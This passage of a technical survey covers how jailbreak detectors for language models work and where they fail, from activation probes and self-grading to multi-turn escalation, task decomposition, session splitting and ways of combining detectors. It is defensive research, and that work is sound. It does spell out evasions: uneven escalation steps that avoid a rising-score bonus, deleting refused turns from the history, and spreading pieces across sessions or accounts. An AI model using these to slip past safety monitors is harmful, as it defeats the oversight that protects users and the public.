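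| Detector | Protected model | AUROC | Caught at 1% | Caught at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | Llama 3 | 0.962 | 17.4% | 74.2% |
| Linear probe | Llama 2 | 0.950 | 36.3% | 70.5% |
| Linear probe | Llama 3 | 0.938 | 41.6% | 68.3% |
| GradSafe | Llama 2 | 0.937 | 22.0% | 69.7% |
| HiddenDetect | Vicuna | 0.930 | 26.8% | 52.9% |

MTK has the highest AUROC in the table and the lowest detection rate at the 1% budget.

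Averages also hide attack families that a detector mostly misses. In 11 of 16 detector-model pairs, at least one sizeable attack family had an AUROC of 0.85 or more but a detection rate below 20% at the 5% false positive budget. For one family of suffix attacks on Llama 2, MTK's detection rate rose from 11.4% to 100% as its measured false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. Most of those attacks scored just below the original threshold, so a small change in harmless traffic could determine whether MTK catches nearly all of them or very few.

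An operator might try to fix such a gap by adding examples of the missed attack. When 200 of MTK's 800 malicious reference prompts were replaced with examples resembling the suffix attack, detection of that attack on Llama 3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, detection fell even for the suffix attack, and the average for the other families dropped from 47.2% to 9.5%. Any change to the examples therefore requires retesting on every attack family.

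On three of the four models, a windowed perplexity filter, which is simpler than the linear probe, detected all of the suffix attacks at the 1% budget, while the probe detected none. The filter did poorly on fluent attacks, where the probe was more useful.

### SelfGrader's token scores

Zhang and colleagues' detector, SelfGrader, uses the model's output probabilities instead of its activations. A prompt with graded examples asks a model to grade how malicious a request is from 0 to 100. SelfGrader then computes a weighted average from the probabilities of the number tokens, rather than using the grade the model would write.

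Averaging the possible grades, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, keeps information that a single written grade would lose. If the model gives a probability of 0.55 to the grade 20 and 0.45 to the grade 90, its most likely written answer is 20, but the weighted average is 51.5, just above the default threshold of 50.

A second prompt asks how benign the request is. If s₊ is the average malicious grade and s₋ the average benign grade, the final score is

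s = 0.5 × s₊ + 0.5 × (100 − s₋).

Removing the second prompt raised the false positive rate from 1.9% to 29.3%. Removing the graded examples raised the share of attack prompts that passed the detector from 2.5% to 70.3%.

The main test used six kinds of attack on Llama 3 8B, including GCG, AutoDAN, translated requests and a multi-turn attack. GuardReasoner, a guard model that reasons before it decides, let through 24.1% of these prompts when it checked them before the reply. SelfGrader did worst on translated requests, letting through 11.8%. In another test, an automated search looked for suffixes that would make the guard allow the request, and SelfGrader blocked every prompt.

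The undefended model answered only about 10% of the attacks, so the share of attacks that passed the detector is more informative than the fall in attack success. The false positive rate was measured on a mix of borderline questions, ordinary instructions, maths problems and coding tasks, and the rate on borderline questions alone may be higher. SelfGrader took 0.77 seconds per prompt and 640 megabytes of extra memory when the protected model was also the grader.

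### Re-triggering the model's safeguards

SmoothLLM changes characters in a prompt to see whether the model starts refusing. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection*, instead change the embeddings, the numbers that represent tokens when they enter the model. They argue that attackers usually need many attempts to find a working jailbreak, so a small change to it should often make the model refuse.

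Their detector changes the embedding of the last token and checks whether the model refuses. It first moves the embedding towards a few points that often caused refusals in earlier experiments, then tries random changes. If any change produces a refusal within a fixed number of attempts, the detector flags the prompt. It has to search because stronger noise does not steadily make refusal more likely. As the researchers increased the noise, refusals and normal answers alternated, and very strong noise produced gibberish.

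Lin and colleagues tested the method on three open models against five attacks, including GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated attack that combines several strategies. They report that the method reduced attack success more than existing defences did, and that it also resisted versions of PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo adapted to it.

False alarms are the main concern. In the researchers' exploratory tests, even an exhaustive search found no noise that made the model refuse a harmless prompt. Their formal test of false alarms used IFEval, a set of instructions about things like format and length. Questions like the one about killing a frozen process would be a harder test, because a model may already be close to refusing them. The risk of a false alarm also grows with the number of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of causing a mistaken refusal, 200 attempts would flag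 18% of harmless prompts.

Harmless prompts also take the most computation to check, because the search can stop early for a jailbreak but must make every allowed attempt before clearing a harmless request. Each attempt requires the model to generate at least the start of a reply.

### Who can use these signals

AlignTree, SALO and linear probes need the protected model's activations, and GradSafe also needs its gradients. A gateway in front of another company's API cannot use these detectors because it receives only the text of the prompt and reply, and perhaps some output probabilities. The model's provider can use them, as can anyone who runs an open model on their own hardware. Anthropic, for example, uses a probe in production.

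A gateway could instead run and probe a small open model, but that model's activations may contain no trace of an encoded request that only the larger model can decode.

SelfGrader is easier to deploy because it needs only the probabilities of number tokens, which can come from a separate model that the gateway runs. Lin and colleagues also describe a version of their method for closed models. It finds suitable noise on an open model, converts the altered embeddings into the nearest words, and sends the reworded prompts to the closed model. If the closed model refuses any of them, the method flags the original prompt. This version, which they evaluated on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, requires no access to the closed model's internals, but the gateway has to pay for the extra calls.

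Because researchers also need access to a model's internals, nearly all these results come from open models with 13 billion parameters or fewer. Hu and colleagues say they don't yet know whether SALO's choice of layers carries over to models with 70 billion parameters or more.

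## Signals from the course of a conversation

In the fraud conversation, much of the evidence is in the order of the requests, each of which goes a little further than the one before. Multi-turn detectors look for patterns like this across messages. Most need only text, so a gateway in front of another company's model can use them if it has the earlier messages.

### Escalation and similar patterns

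The best-known example of escalation is Crescendo, an attack that Mark Russinovich, Ahmed Salem and Ronen Eldan published in 2024. The attacker, usually a second language model, starts with background questions. Each new request builds on the last reply and goes one step further, until the forbidden request looks like a natural continuation. If the target model refuses, the attacker deletes that exchange and tries again with different wording.

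*PsychoPass* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) ran Crescendo 7,525 times against four open models, with at most eight turns and two retries per attempt. A judge model counted 69.6% of the attempts as successes, and the successful ones took 3.3 turns on average.

With many APIs, an attacker who retries after a refusal can leave the refused exchange out of the conversation, because the client sends the whole history with every request. A detector that reads only the submitted history will then miss the refusal.

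Task decomposition splits the goal into pieces instead of approaching it gradually. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define it as a series of requests that together achieve a harmful goal, although none does so alone. The last request need not be any more suspicious than the first. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, uses GPT-4o to split 253 harmful tasks into three to nine subtasks each. It then runs every subtask separately through three guard models to check that it looks harmless.

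A user who rewords a refused request keeps the same goal and changes only the presentation. In *Intent-Oriented Systematization of Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreaks*, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) compared rewording with asking outright and with escalation, using the same harmful requests for all three. The table gives attack success rates.

| Strategy | Llama 3 | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
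|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking outright | 34% | 43% | 12% | 5% |
| Rewording after refusal | 37% | 45% | 18% | 9% |
| Escalation | 96% | 82% | 71% | 44% |

Rewording raised the success rate by two to six percentage points, and escalation raised it by 39 to 62 points. In another test, Li and colleagues put questions of varying harmfulness before a final harmful request. On Llama 3, the attack succeeded 82% of the time when the questions grew steadily more harmful and 48% when they came in random order. On Mistral, it succeeded every time in either order. A detector that flags only steadily rising risk could therefore miss attacks that work on some models.

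An attacker can also put a single malicious message late in an otherwise harmless conversation. This leaves no trend to detect, but a detector that checks each message separately may catch it.

### Four ways to score a conversation

Suppose a detector gives each user message a score between 0 and 1. A service can act on the latest score, the highest score so far, or a running total. It can also give the whole conversation to one model for a single score. The router described earlier uses the highest contrastive score so far.

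Suppose the first four messages in the fraud conversation score 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.45. The fifth scores 0.85 if the user asks outright for a scam message, but only 0.10 if the user writes "now turn that into a finished message". These scores and the whole-conversation scores in the table are invented.

| Rule | Threshold | Outright request | "Turn that into a finished message" |
|---|---|---|---|
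| Last turn only | 0.70 | 0.85, flagged | 0.10, passed |
| Highest turn | 0.70 | 0.85, flagged | 0.45, passed |
| Running total | 1.50 | 1.75, flagged | 1.00, passed |
| Whole conversation | 0.70 | 0.90, flagged | 0.90, flagged |

A model must read the earlier messages to work out what "that" means. A real detector might still get it wrong, so the experiments below matter more than the invented scores.

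If a service checks every message as it arrives, the last-turn and highest-turn rules flag the same conversations, but their scores can differ afterwards. For example, if the user's sixth message is "thanks", the last-turn score drops to almost zero, while the highest-turn score stays at 0.85 and other checks can still use it.

A lower threshold of 0.90 would let the running total catch the second version. But a harmless chat with ten messages that each score 0.10 would also reach 1.00. One remedy is to subtract an allowance k for the score of a typical harmless message:

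Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + sₜ − k).

Engineers use this method, called CUSUM, to detect changes in a series of measurements. With k = 0.15, the ten-message chat stays at zero. The fraud conversation reaches 0.35 at the fourth message, so a threshold of 0.25 would catch both versions. It would also flag everyone who got as far as asking for the outline, including a teacher.

Averaging the scores removes the effect of length but also discards persistence. As Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, points out, a conversation in which every turn scores 0.5 has an average of 0.5 however long it lasts. Corll's alternative scores each turn with regular expressions and then computes

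score = highest turn + 0.45 × share of turns with a match + 0.15 × (number of pattern categories − 1).

The last term is zero if nothing matches. The rule adds a bonus if scores rise over at least the last three turns, and another if the user keeps sending nearly the same message. It blocks at a total of 0.7. Four turns that each score 0.5 in one category give 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95, while a single match worth 0.3 in four turns gives 0.41.

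This rule caught 90.8% of 588 attacks and flagged 1.2% of 10,066 harmless conversations. However, Corll assembled 579 of the attacks from sentences in four of the detector's own pattern categories, which makes the detection rate higher than it would be on independent attacks. The rule caught none of a separate set of Crescendo-style conversations, because their messages contained no suspicious phrases for it to add up.

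The bonus for rising scores is also easy to avoid. In one of Li and colleagues' tests on Llama 3, the harmfulness of the questions rose by one level, then two, then none, then one. Attacks with this schedule succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 68% for four equal steps. If a detector's scores followed those levels, the step with no increase would be enough to avoid the bonus.

### Must some message look suspicious?

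The highest-turn rule works only if at least one message in an attack looks adversarial by itself. This is true of a single late malicious message, and of escalation if the user eventually states the request openly. In decomposition, there may be no such message. If an attacker splits a goal into seven questions that each score 0.15, the highest turn score is 0.15, and the CUSUM total in the example above stays at zero.

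In practice, the pieces of a harmful request may still carry a weak trace of its goal. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, split two kinds of biology question into smaller questions: those that safety-trained models refuse and ordinary ones that they answer. Llama Guard 3 distinguished the two sets of pieces with an AUROC of only 0.60, compared with 0.71 for jailbreak prompts made from the same kinds of question. Fine-tuning on a fifth of the data raised these figures to 0.76 and 0.89.

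The guard was fine-tuned on the same attack, so 0.76 is a favourable result for the defender. A rule based on the highest-scoring turn would probably do worse in long conversations, where false alarms accumulate. The assumption therefore fails often enough that a service should not rely on that rule to detect decomposition.

Reading more of a conversation helps, but it can be hard to tell when it became harmful. Pramod and colleagues turned 582 harmful decompositions and 583 harmless ones into simulated conversations with an AI agent that could use tools. Monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUROC of 0.95 on these attacks. A flag anywhere in the conversation counts toward AUROC, so the researchers also checked whether the first flag came at a useful time.

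In one example, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A flag counts as timely only between messages 25 and 68. Under this stricter test, all 17 monitor configurations did poorly on decomposition attacks.

The distinction matters in ordinary chat too. Suppose a user asks about the history of email fraud and later asks for a scam message. A detector that flags the first question gets credit for a detection, although the user has done nothing wrong at that point. A detector that flags the conversation only after the service has delivered the scam message gets the same credit, although it is too late to block the message.

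### Zscaler's two-stage detector

Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, trained a detector to read whole conversations with less computation. They work for Zscaler, a security company with a commercial interest in the result.

A small language model with 278 million parameters processes each message separately. It summarizes the message as 768 numbers and also produces a list of numbers for each token. A second module with four layers then compares the summaries with one another (self-attention), which can reveal that a user has returned to an earlier topic. The module also uses the individual tokens (cross-attention), so a revealing phrase can affect the result even if the summary has lost it. It combines all this information into one probability that the conversation is a jailbreak.

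Processing messages separately saves computation because a standard language model compares every token with every other. If 24 messages of 256 tokens are joined into one text, each layer compares about 37.7 million pairs. If the messages are processed separately, each layer compares about 1.6 million, and the second module adds relatively few. However, the detector cuts off each message at 256 tokens and keeps only the latest 24 messages, counting both the user's and the assistant's. It doesn't use the final reply, so a service can run it before generating that reply.

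The researchers trained the detector on 98,626 conversations, about half of them jailbreaks, and tested it on 14,038 others. They compared it with general models and with versions of the detector that lacked some parts. One of these versions, mean pooling, replaces the second module with a simple average of the message summaries.

| Detector | Attacks caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full detector | 92.1% | 2.8% |
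| Without cross-attention | 90.8% | 5.1% |
| Without self-attention | 78.3% | 3.0% |
| Mean pooling | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted | 78.3% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted | 66.1% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, latest four turns | 36.2% | 3.4% |

Zscaler's detector had an advantage over Claude in this comparison. Its training data covered eight kinds of attack, most of which also appear in the test, and the researchers generated 3,211 of the 5,856 test attacks themselves. They removed test conversations that shared certain messages with the training set, but attacks from similar generators may still have a common style. Claude had no training on these attacks, and the paper doesn't include Claude's prompt.

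Mean pooling is a fairer comparison because that version was trained on the same data. It did about as well as Claude Opus 4.7, so training on the attack types does not explain the full detector's whole lead. The full detector beat mean pooling by 16.5 percentage points, which is good evidence that relations between messages matter, although a more flexible module can also learn more of the patterns specific to the generators.

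The 92.1% figure is weaker evidence about decomposition. Only 2,095 of the 48,339 training jailbreaks were decomposition attacks, and only 94 of the test attacks came from a collection that breaks harmful requests into fragments. The figure would hardly change even if the detector missed all 94.

False alarms would be a serious problem in ordinary use. If one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, the detector would flag about 28,000 harmless conversations for every 92 attacks it caught, a precision of about 0.3%.

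### The path through meaning

Another approach ignores what the messages say and measures how the conversation moves. Ozmen and Majumdar turn each message into a vector, which makes the conversation a path from v₁ to v_N. They measure its length L, its net displacement D and its directness η:

L = Σ |vᵢ₊₁ − vᵢ|, D = |v_N − v₁|, η = D / L.

If a conversation covers a distance of 10 but ends 5 from its starting point, its directness is 0.5. The fraud conversation would probably follow a fairly direct path, but so might a conversation in which a student moves from background reading to a specific question.

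Simple classifiers using these and other measures separated successful Crescendo attacks from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.991. Nearly all of the separation came from conversation length, because attacks stopped as soon as they succeeded and otherwise continued to the limit of eight turns. Removing the number of turns from the data barely changed the result, because path length also increases with the number of turns.

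When the researchers compared only the first six turns of conversations that lasted at least that long, the AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. With only the first two turns, it was 0.61. This is a small signal, and the successful attacks in the six-turn comparison were unusually long. The published figures imply that they made up only about 12% of all successful attacks, since most ended before the sixth turn.

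More importantly, the test contained no harmless conversations. It shows that the path gives some indication of whether a Crescendo attack will succeed, which is a different task from distinguishing attacks from harmless conversations. The working paper also reports that Llama Guard 4 did no better than chance after four turns, but Llama Guard is built to recognise unsafe content, and both groups consisted of attempts to obtain it.

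The warning about length also applies to other detectors. Hu and colleagues at Zscaler found that their detector gave more weight to late messages in jailbreaks than in harmless conversations, and interpreted this as a sign that it had learned to recognise escalation. A difference in length could partly explain this pattern if the jailbreaks were longer. The test included 278 long harmless conversations as a control, but comparing conversations of equal length would be more convincing.

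### Reasoning about the whole conversation

*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) trains the protected model to examine the conversation itself. Before each reply, the model lists any of 11 manipulation cues it finds, such as claims of authority, gradual escalation or task splitting. It rates a harmless and a harmful reading of the user's intent from 1 to 10, much as ARBITER weighs two readings of a single prompt. It then assigns a jailbreak score from 1 to 5 and decides whether to answer normally, answer cautiously or decline.

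The cautious option could suit the fourth turn of the fraud conversation. The model could explain how a typical scam works without supplying wording that someone could reuse.

TRACE's training data included 4,000 attack conversations, 2,400 ordinary ones and 600 harmless ones on sensitive subjects. On Llama 3.1 8B, TRACE reduced the average success rate of seven multi-turn attacks from 74.9% to 14.5%. Two of the seven were absent from training, and their success rates fell to 20.0% and 19.2%, so the training also helped against attacks it did not include. With STAIR, the best of six other defences, the average success rate was 31.4%, although STAIR did better than TRACE against Crescendo (10.0% compared with 14.2%).

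TRACE also avoided STAIR's main drawback, over-refusal. It fully answered an average of 93.3% of the harmless prompts in two over-refusal tests, about the same as the undefended model, while STAIR fully answered 53.1%.

TRACE found at least one of these cues in 4% of attack conversations at the first turn and 85% at the seventh, but almost none in harmless conversations. However, the ordinary conversations in the study's data did not involve sensitive topics, and both over-refusal tests consist of single prompts. It is therefore uncertain how often TRACE would refuse a teacher who spends seven turns discussing email fraud.

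The reasoning adds an average of 251 tokens per turn in harmless conversations and 521 in attacks. Only someone who can retrain the protected model can use the method. Miah and colleagues also warn that an attacker who knows the format could try to manipulate the reasoning.

A developer who can't retrain the model can use a separate one to detect jailbreaks. OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection*, an undated documentation page, describes a guardrail that gives a language model up to ten turns of the conversation by default. The model returns a verdict and a confidence score, and the guardrail blocks the request if the confidence reaches the developer's threshold. It looks for manipulation rather than harmful content in general, so it may miss a harmful request split into plain, polite questions.

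| Model used by the guardrail | AUROC | Caught at 1% false positives | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.999 | 100% | 3.0 s |
| GPT-5 | 0.994 | 99.7% | 7.4 s |
| GPT-4.1 mini (default) | 0.928 | 0% | 1.5 s |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.813 | 0% | 7.1 s |

The default model, GPT-4.1 mini, probably scored 0% because it gives its highest confidence score to roughly 3% of harmless conversations, so no threshold can flag just 1% of them and still catch attacks. When it caught 90% of attacks, its precision was 96.8% on a test in which half the conversations were attacks, which implies a false positive rate of about 3%. With one attack in 10,000 conversations, its precision would be about 0.3%, the same as the Zscaler detector's.

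GPT-4.1's nearly perfect score is limited evidence of how well it detects jailbreaks. Three-quarters of the attacks in the source data came from a single collection, and GPT-4.1 itself wrote the harmless conversations by expanding single prompts into five turns. Real chats can be much harder to classify; the gradient-based detector had a high false positive rate on them.

### Attacks split across sessions

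In what Li and colleagues call session splitting, the attacker sends each piece of a task in a separate chat and combines the answers elsewhere. A detector that examines each conversation separately cannot detect this attack, however accurate it is. In the fraud example, one chat might contain only the question about why victims believed the messages, which gives the service no reason to intervene.

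Brown and colleagues measured how much this helps an attacker, using 50 difficult biology questions that safety-trained models usually refuse. When asked directly, GPT-5 gave the right answer 1.3% of the time. They then had a weak model without safeguards split each question into smaller ones, send them to GPT-5 separately and work out an answer from the replies. This method succeeded 50.6% of the time, compared with 18.7% for the best conventional jailbreak tested. The questions were multiple choice, so guessing would have produced some right answers, but the gap is too large for guessing to explain. The weak model can run on the attacker's own computer, in which case GPT-5's provider never receives the harmful question.

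To detect such attacks, a service has to keep a record for each user. The simplest record holds the user's latest queries, but an attacker can push the relevant ones out by asking many harmless questions. Brown and colleagues instead scored every prompt separately and kept the 30 most suspicious from a history of up to 400. They then gave those 30 together to a language model, which classified the user. With Llama 3 70B as the classifier, this raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.86. With a fine-tuned Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79.

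This record partly depends on the same assumption as the highest-turn rule. If the pieces of an attack look no more suspicious than the user's other questions, many of those pieces will not be among the 30. The researchers found that mixing in harmless queries still caused many more false positives.

A longer history may also remain ambiguous. Brown and colleagues cite the case of a man who set off a bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, all of which someone who shoots for sport could also ask.

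A per-user record also requires the service to know which sessions belong to the same person. If an attacker uses a different account for each piece, each record contains only one harmless question. If the attacker spreads the pieces over several companies' models, no single company has all the evidence.

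## Ways of joining signals into one decision

A service that runs several detectors has to turn their results into one decision. Suppose it runs four: a lexical filter, a guard model, an activation probe and a conversation detector. Each catches 60% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless requests, and their errors are independent. Real detectors often fail on the same prompts, so calculations from these figures only show how each way of combining the results behaves.

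### The veto rule

Under a veto rule, the service blocks a request if any detector flags it. All four detectors pass a harmless request 0.99⁴ = 96.1% of the time, so the rule blocks 3.9% of harmless requests. It also catches 1 − 0.4⁴ = 97.4% of attacks, compared with 60% for a single detector.

To keep the total false positive rate at 1%, each of the four detectors must have a false positive rate of 1 − 0.99^(1/4), or about 0.25%. That means raising every threshold, which lowers each detector's detection rate. If each then catches 45% of attacks instead of 60%, the four together catch 90.8%.

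The operator can divide the allowance unequally. The probe could run at 0.7% and the other three at 0.1% each, which also totals about 1%. This makes sense if allowing more false positives lets the probe catch many more jailbreaks but the others only a few more.

If their errors are not independent, four detectors that each flag 1% of harmless requests could together flag between 1%, if they all flag the same requests, and 4%, if they never overlap. An operator can measure the actual rate by running all four on the same harmless traffic and calculating the share of requests that at least one flags.

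### Majority vote

A voting rule that requires at least two of the four detectors to flag a request lowers the false positive rate to 0.06% and the detection rate to 82.1%. Requiring at least three lowers them to 0.0004% and 47.5%. On a service with 100 attacks in a million requests, the two-vote rule would catch 82 attacks and raise about 590 false alarms. Its precision would be 12%, compared with about 0.2% for the veto rule.

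These figures overstate how well voting works, because when one detector wrongly flags a harmless request, another often does too. The question about killing a frozen process could trigger both a phrase list and a similarity check. Voting also works badly when each detector specialises in a different kind of attack, since the others will outvote the one that detects the attack.

In *GuardrailAgent*, Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) give figures that show this. They ran the same attacks against several existing detectors, including Meta's PromptGuard, which checks only prompts, and OpenAI Moderation and Llama Guard 4, which check both prompts and replies. The AIM and DevMode attacks use personas that supposedly have no rules, and WildJailbreak is a varied collection of attacks. The last two columns give the range of combined detection rates possible under a veto rule and a two-out-of-three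 vote, given each detector's separate rate.

| Attack | PromptGuard | OpenAI Moderation | Llama Guard 4 | Veto rule | Two of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 43.8% | 49.2% | 54.0% | 54.0–100% | 23.5–73.5% |
| AIM | 100% | 55.2% | 49.0% | 100% | 55.2–100% |
| DevMode | 100% | 40.4% | 64.8% | 100% | 64.8–100% |
| Base64 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

A vote would miss every Base64 attack, although Llama Guard 4 caught them all. The veto rule would catch all the attacks in three of the four rows. It would also flag between 2.2% and 2.9% of the study's harmless prompts, mostly because of OpenAI Moderation. Without that detector, it would still catch every attack in those three rows and would flag at most 0.7% of the harmless prompts. But a language model wrote these harmless prompts, and real traffic would probably produce more false alarms.

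### Weighted averages

Votes and vetoes treat a score just above the threshold the same as one near the maximum, whereas a weighted average reflects the difference. Suppose the detectors give the following scores, and the service flags an average of 0.50 or more.

| Request | Lexical | Guard | Probe | Conversation | Equal weights | Half the weight on the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process question | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
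| Encoded request | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.54 |

The last column gives the probe a weight of 0.5, the guard and conversation detector 0.2 each, and the lexical filter 0.1. Both averages pass the process question, which a veto rule with a threshold of 0.70 would block. The equal average also passes the encoded request, because low scores from the guard and the conversation detector pull the average below 0.50. The second set of weights blocks that request but may miss attacks that only the lexical filter recognises.

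Scores from different detectors must be comparable before they are combined. One guard might give most harmless prompts 0.001, which makes 0.30 alarming, while an embedding detector gives ordinary prompts 0.40. A simple remedy is to replace each score with the share of harmless prompts that score lower. A prompt at 0.99 on this scale scored higher than 99% of harmless prompts, whichever detector produced the score. The operator has to repeat this conversion if the traffic changes.

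### Trained combiners

A trained combiner learns the weights from labelled examples. Logistic regression has the same form as the linear probe described earlier, but with detector scores in place of activations:

log-odds of an attack = b + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ.

If the detectors' errors are independent, we can calculate by hand what such a combiner should learn. A detector that catches 60% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless requests multiplies the odds of an attack by 60 (0.60 / 0.01) when it flags a request, and by about 0.40 (0.40 / 0.99) when it doesn't. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, the odds start at 1 to 9,999.

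| Detectors that flag the request | Probability of an attack |
|---|---|
| One of four | 0.04% |
| Two of four | 5.6% |
| Three of four | 90% |
| All four | 99.9% |

A request with one or two flags is still probably harmless, so sending it to another check makes more sense than refusing it.

The calculation overcounts evidence if two detectors respond to the same feature. If they always flag the same requests, the second flag adds no evidence, but the calculation still multiplies by 60 twice. A combiner trained on both scores can learn to split the weight between them. More flexible combiners, such as AlignTree's random forest, can also learn that a signal matters only in some circumstances. For example, a high-entropy string might count for little by itself but a lot when the probe score is also high.

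Training a combiner requires conversations with every signal recorded, which is more data than a fixed rule needs. The detectors should not have been trained on these conversations. Otherwise, a detector that has memorised its training data will look more reliable than it is, and the combiner will give it too much weight. If half of the training examples are attacks but only one in 10,000 real requests is, the operator also has to subtract about 9.2 (the natural logarithm of 9,999) from the combiner's log-odds before converting them to a probability.

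### Cascades

In a cascade, a fast detector screens every request and sends the suspicious ones to a slower detector, which makes the decision. Suppose the fast detector catches 95% of attacks and flags 5% of harmless requests. The slower one confirms 90% of the attacks it receives and wrongly confirms 4% of the harmless requests. The cascade catches 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of attacks and has a false positive rate of 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.2%.

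On a million requests that include 100 attacks, the combined system would block about 86 attacks and 2,000 harmless requests, a precision of 4%. The lightweight detector alone would block 95 attacks and 50,000 harmless requests.

A cascade saves a lot of time because few requests reach the slower detector. If the fast check takes 5 milliseconds and the slower one takes 0.66 seconds, as the reasoning guard ARBITER does, the average is 38 milliseconds per request, compared with 665 if both ran on every request. However, the 5% of attacks that the fast detector misses never reach the slower one, so the operator should set the first threshold low and accept many false alarms at that stage. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a production cascade of this kind.

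### A multi-stage filter that can only block

Some systems run detectors that need little computation first but let each one block a request on its own, which is a veto rule in a fixed order. This saves computation only on blocked requests, because a harmless request must pass every stage. When attacks make up one request in 10,000, blocking them early saves almost no computation.

*Efficient Jailbreak Mitigation Using Semantic Linear Classification in a Multi-Staged Pipeline* (Rao, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tests a filter built this way. One stage is a linear support vector machine (SVM) that uses TF-IDF word weights. Another compares the prompt's embedding with attacks stored in a vector database. A third blocks the prompt if a trained toxicity classifier or a trained jailbreak classifier flags any part of it. The researchers also tried Google's guard model ShieldGemma and YARA rules,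 a pattern format that security analysts use to identify malware.

The test ran 1,456 attacks through three versions of the filter. The prompts that got through went to gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and another language model judged whether the attacks had succeeded.

| Stages | Blocked | Passed | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector database, classifiers | 737 | 719 | 15 |
| YARA rules, classifiers, vector database, ShieldGemma | 957 | 499 | 4 |
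| SVM, vector database, classifiers | 1,405 | 51 | 0 |

In the last version, the SVM alone seems to account for every blocked attack, although Rao and colleagues credit the combination. When they tested each detector separately, the SVM blocked 1,405 of 1,456 attacks (96.5%), exactly as many as the three stages together. The two classifiers alone blocked 737 (50.6%), the same number as the classifiers and vector database together. If both tests used the same attacks, as the figures imply, the vector database caught no attack that the classifiers missed, and neither of these stages caught one that the SVM missed.

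The additional stages can still add false alarms. The SVM blocked 13.0% of harmless prompts and the classifiers blocked 5.5%, so the three-stage filter must block at least 13.0% of them. The paper says the SVM rarely blocks harmless prompts because its specificity is 96.5%. But the paper defines harmless prompts as the positive class, so specificity here is the share of attacks blocked.

The absence of successful attacks against the strongest version is also weaker evidence than it looks. Only about 2% of the attacks that passed the weakest version succeeded (15 of 719), so the model itself resisted nearly all of them. If each of the 51 attacks that passed the strongest version had the same chance of success, there would be about a one-in-three chance that all of them failed.

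The published times are hard to interpret. Adding the SVM raised the average from 30 to 47 seconds, although the SVM should have blocked most attacks before the slower stages ran. The times also cover only attacks. Harmless prompts have to go through every stage, so they might take even longer.

### When each check can run

The order of the checks also affects how long a user waits.

| Time of check | Signals available | Added wait |
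|---|---|---|
| Before the model runs | Wording, embeddings, guard verdict on the prompt and history | The check's running time |
| While the model reads the prompt | Activations and, for some detectors, gradients | Almost none for a linear probe, seconds for gradients |
| During the reply | New tokens and their activations | The time needed to fill a buffer |
| After the reply, before delivery | The complete exchange | Generation time plus the check |
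| After delivery | The exchange and the user's other conversations | None, but the service can no longer block that reply |

When checks run in parallel, the user waits only for the slowest one instead of for each in turn. For example, a 5-millisecond phrase search, a 15-millisecond embedding comparison and a 70-millisecond guard take 70 milliseconds in parallel and 90 in sequence. Running them in parallel uses more computation when an early check would have blocked the request, but that is rare in ordinary traffic.

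A service can also start generating the reply while it checks the prompt, as long as it holds the text back until the checks finish. Suppose the model takes 0.4 seconds to produce its first token. A 70-millisecond guard adds no wait, while a 0.66-second guard adds 0.26 seconds. The service wastes some computation on requests it later blocks.

Checking a reply as it is generated requires a buffer if the user should never see unchecked text. At 50 tokens per second, a 30-token buffer delays the start of the reply by 0.6 seconds. The rest can then stream at normal speed, 30 tokens behind the model. The *TERM* monitor described earlier flagged about 77% of attack prompts within 30 tokens. If the monitor raises an alarm at token 200, however, the user has already received the first 170 tokens.

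Holding back the whole reply until it has been checked avoids this but prevents streaming, so a service might do it only for requests that an earlier detector flagged as suspicious. If those are 5% of traffic and a reply takes six seconds, the average added wait across all requests is about 0.3 seconds plus 5% of the check's running time, but the affected users would notice the delay.

### The latest message, the history and the reply

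The fraud conversation shows why a service might combine checks from different points on the request path. Suppose the service scores the latest message alone, the latest message together with the earlier conversation, and the model's draft reply. It gives the first two scores a weight of 0.3 each and the third a weight of 0.4. The service answers cautiously when the combined score reaches 0.45 and refuses when it reaches 0.70. All the scores, weights and thresholds here are invented.

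| Turn | Message | History | Draft reply | Weighted average | Root mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. History of email fraud | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 2. Why victims believed it | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 3. Features of known examples | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 4. Outline of a typical example | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 5. "Now turn that into a finished message" | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.76 |

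For message score m, history score h and reply score r, the root mean square is

√(0.3m² + 0.3h² + 0.4r²).

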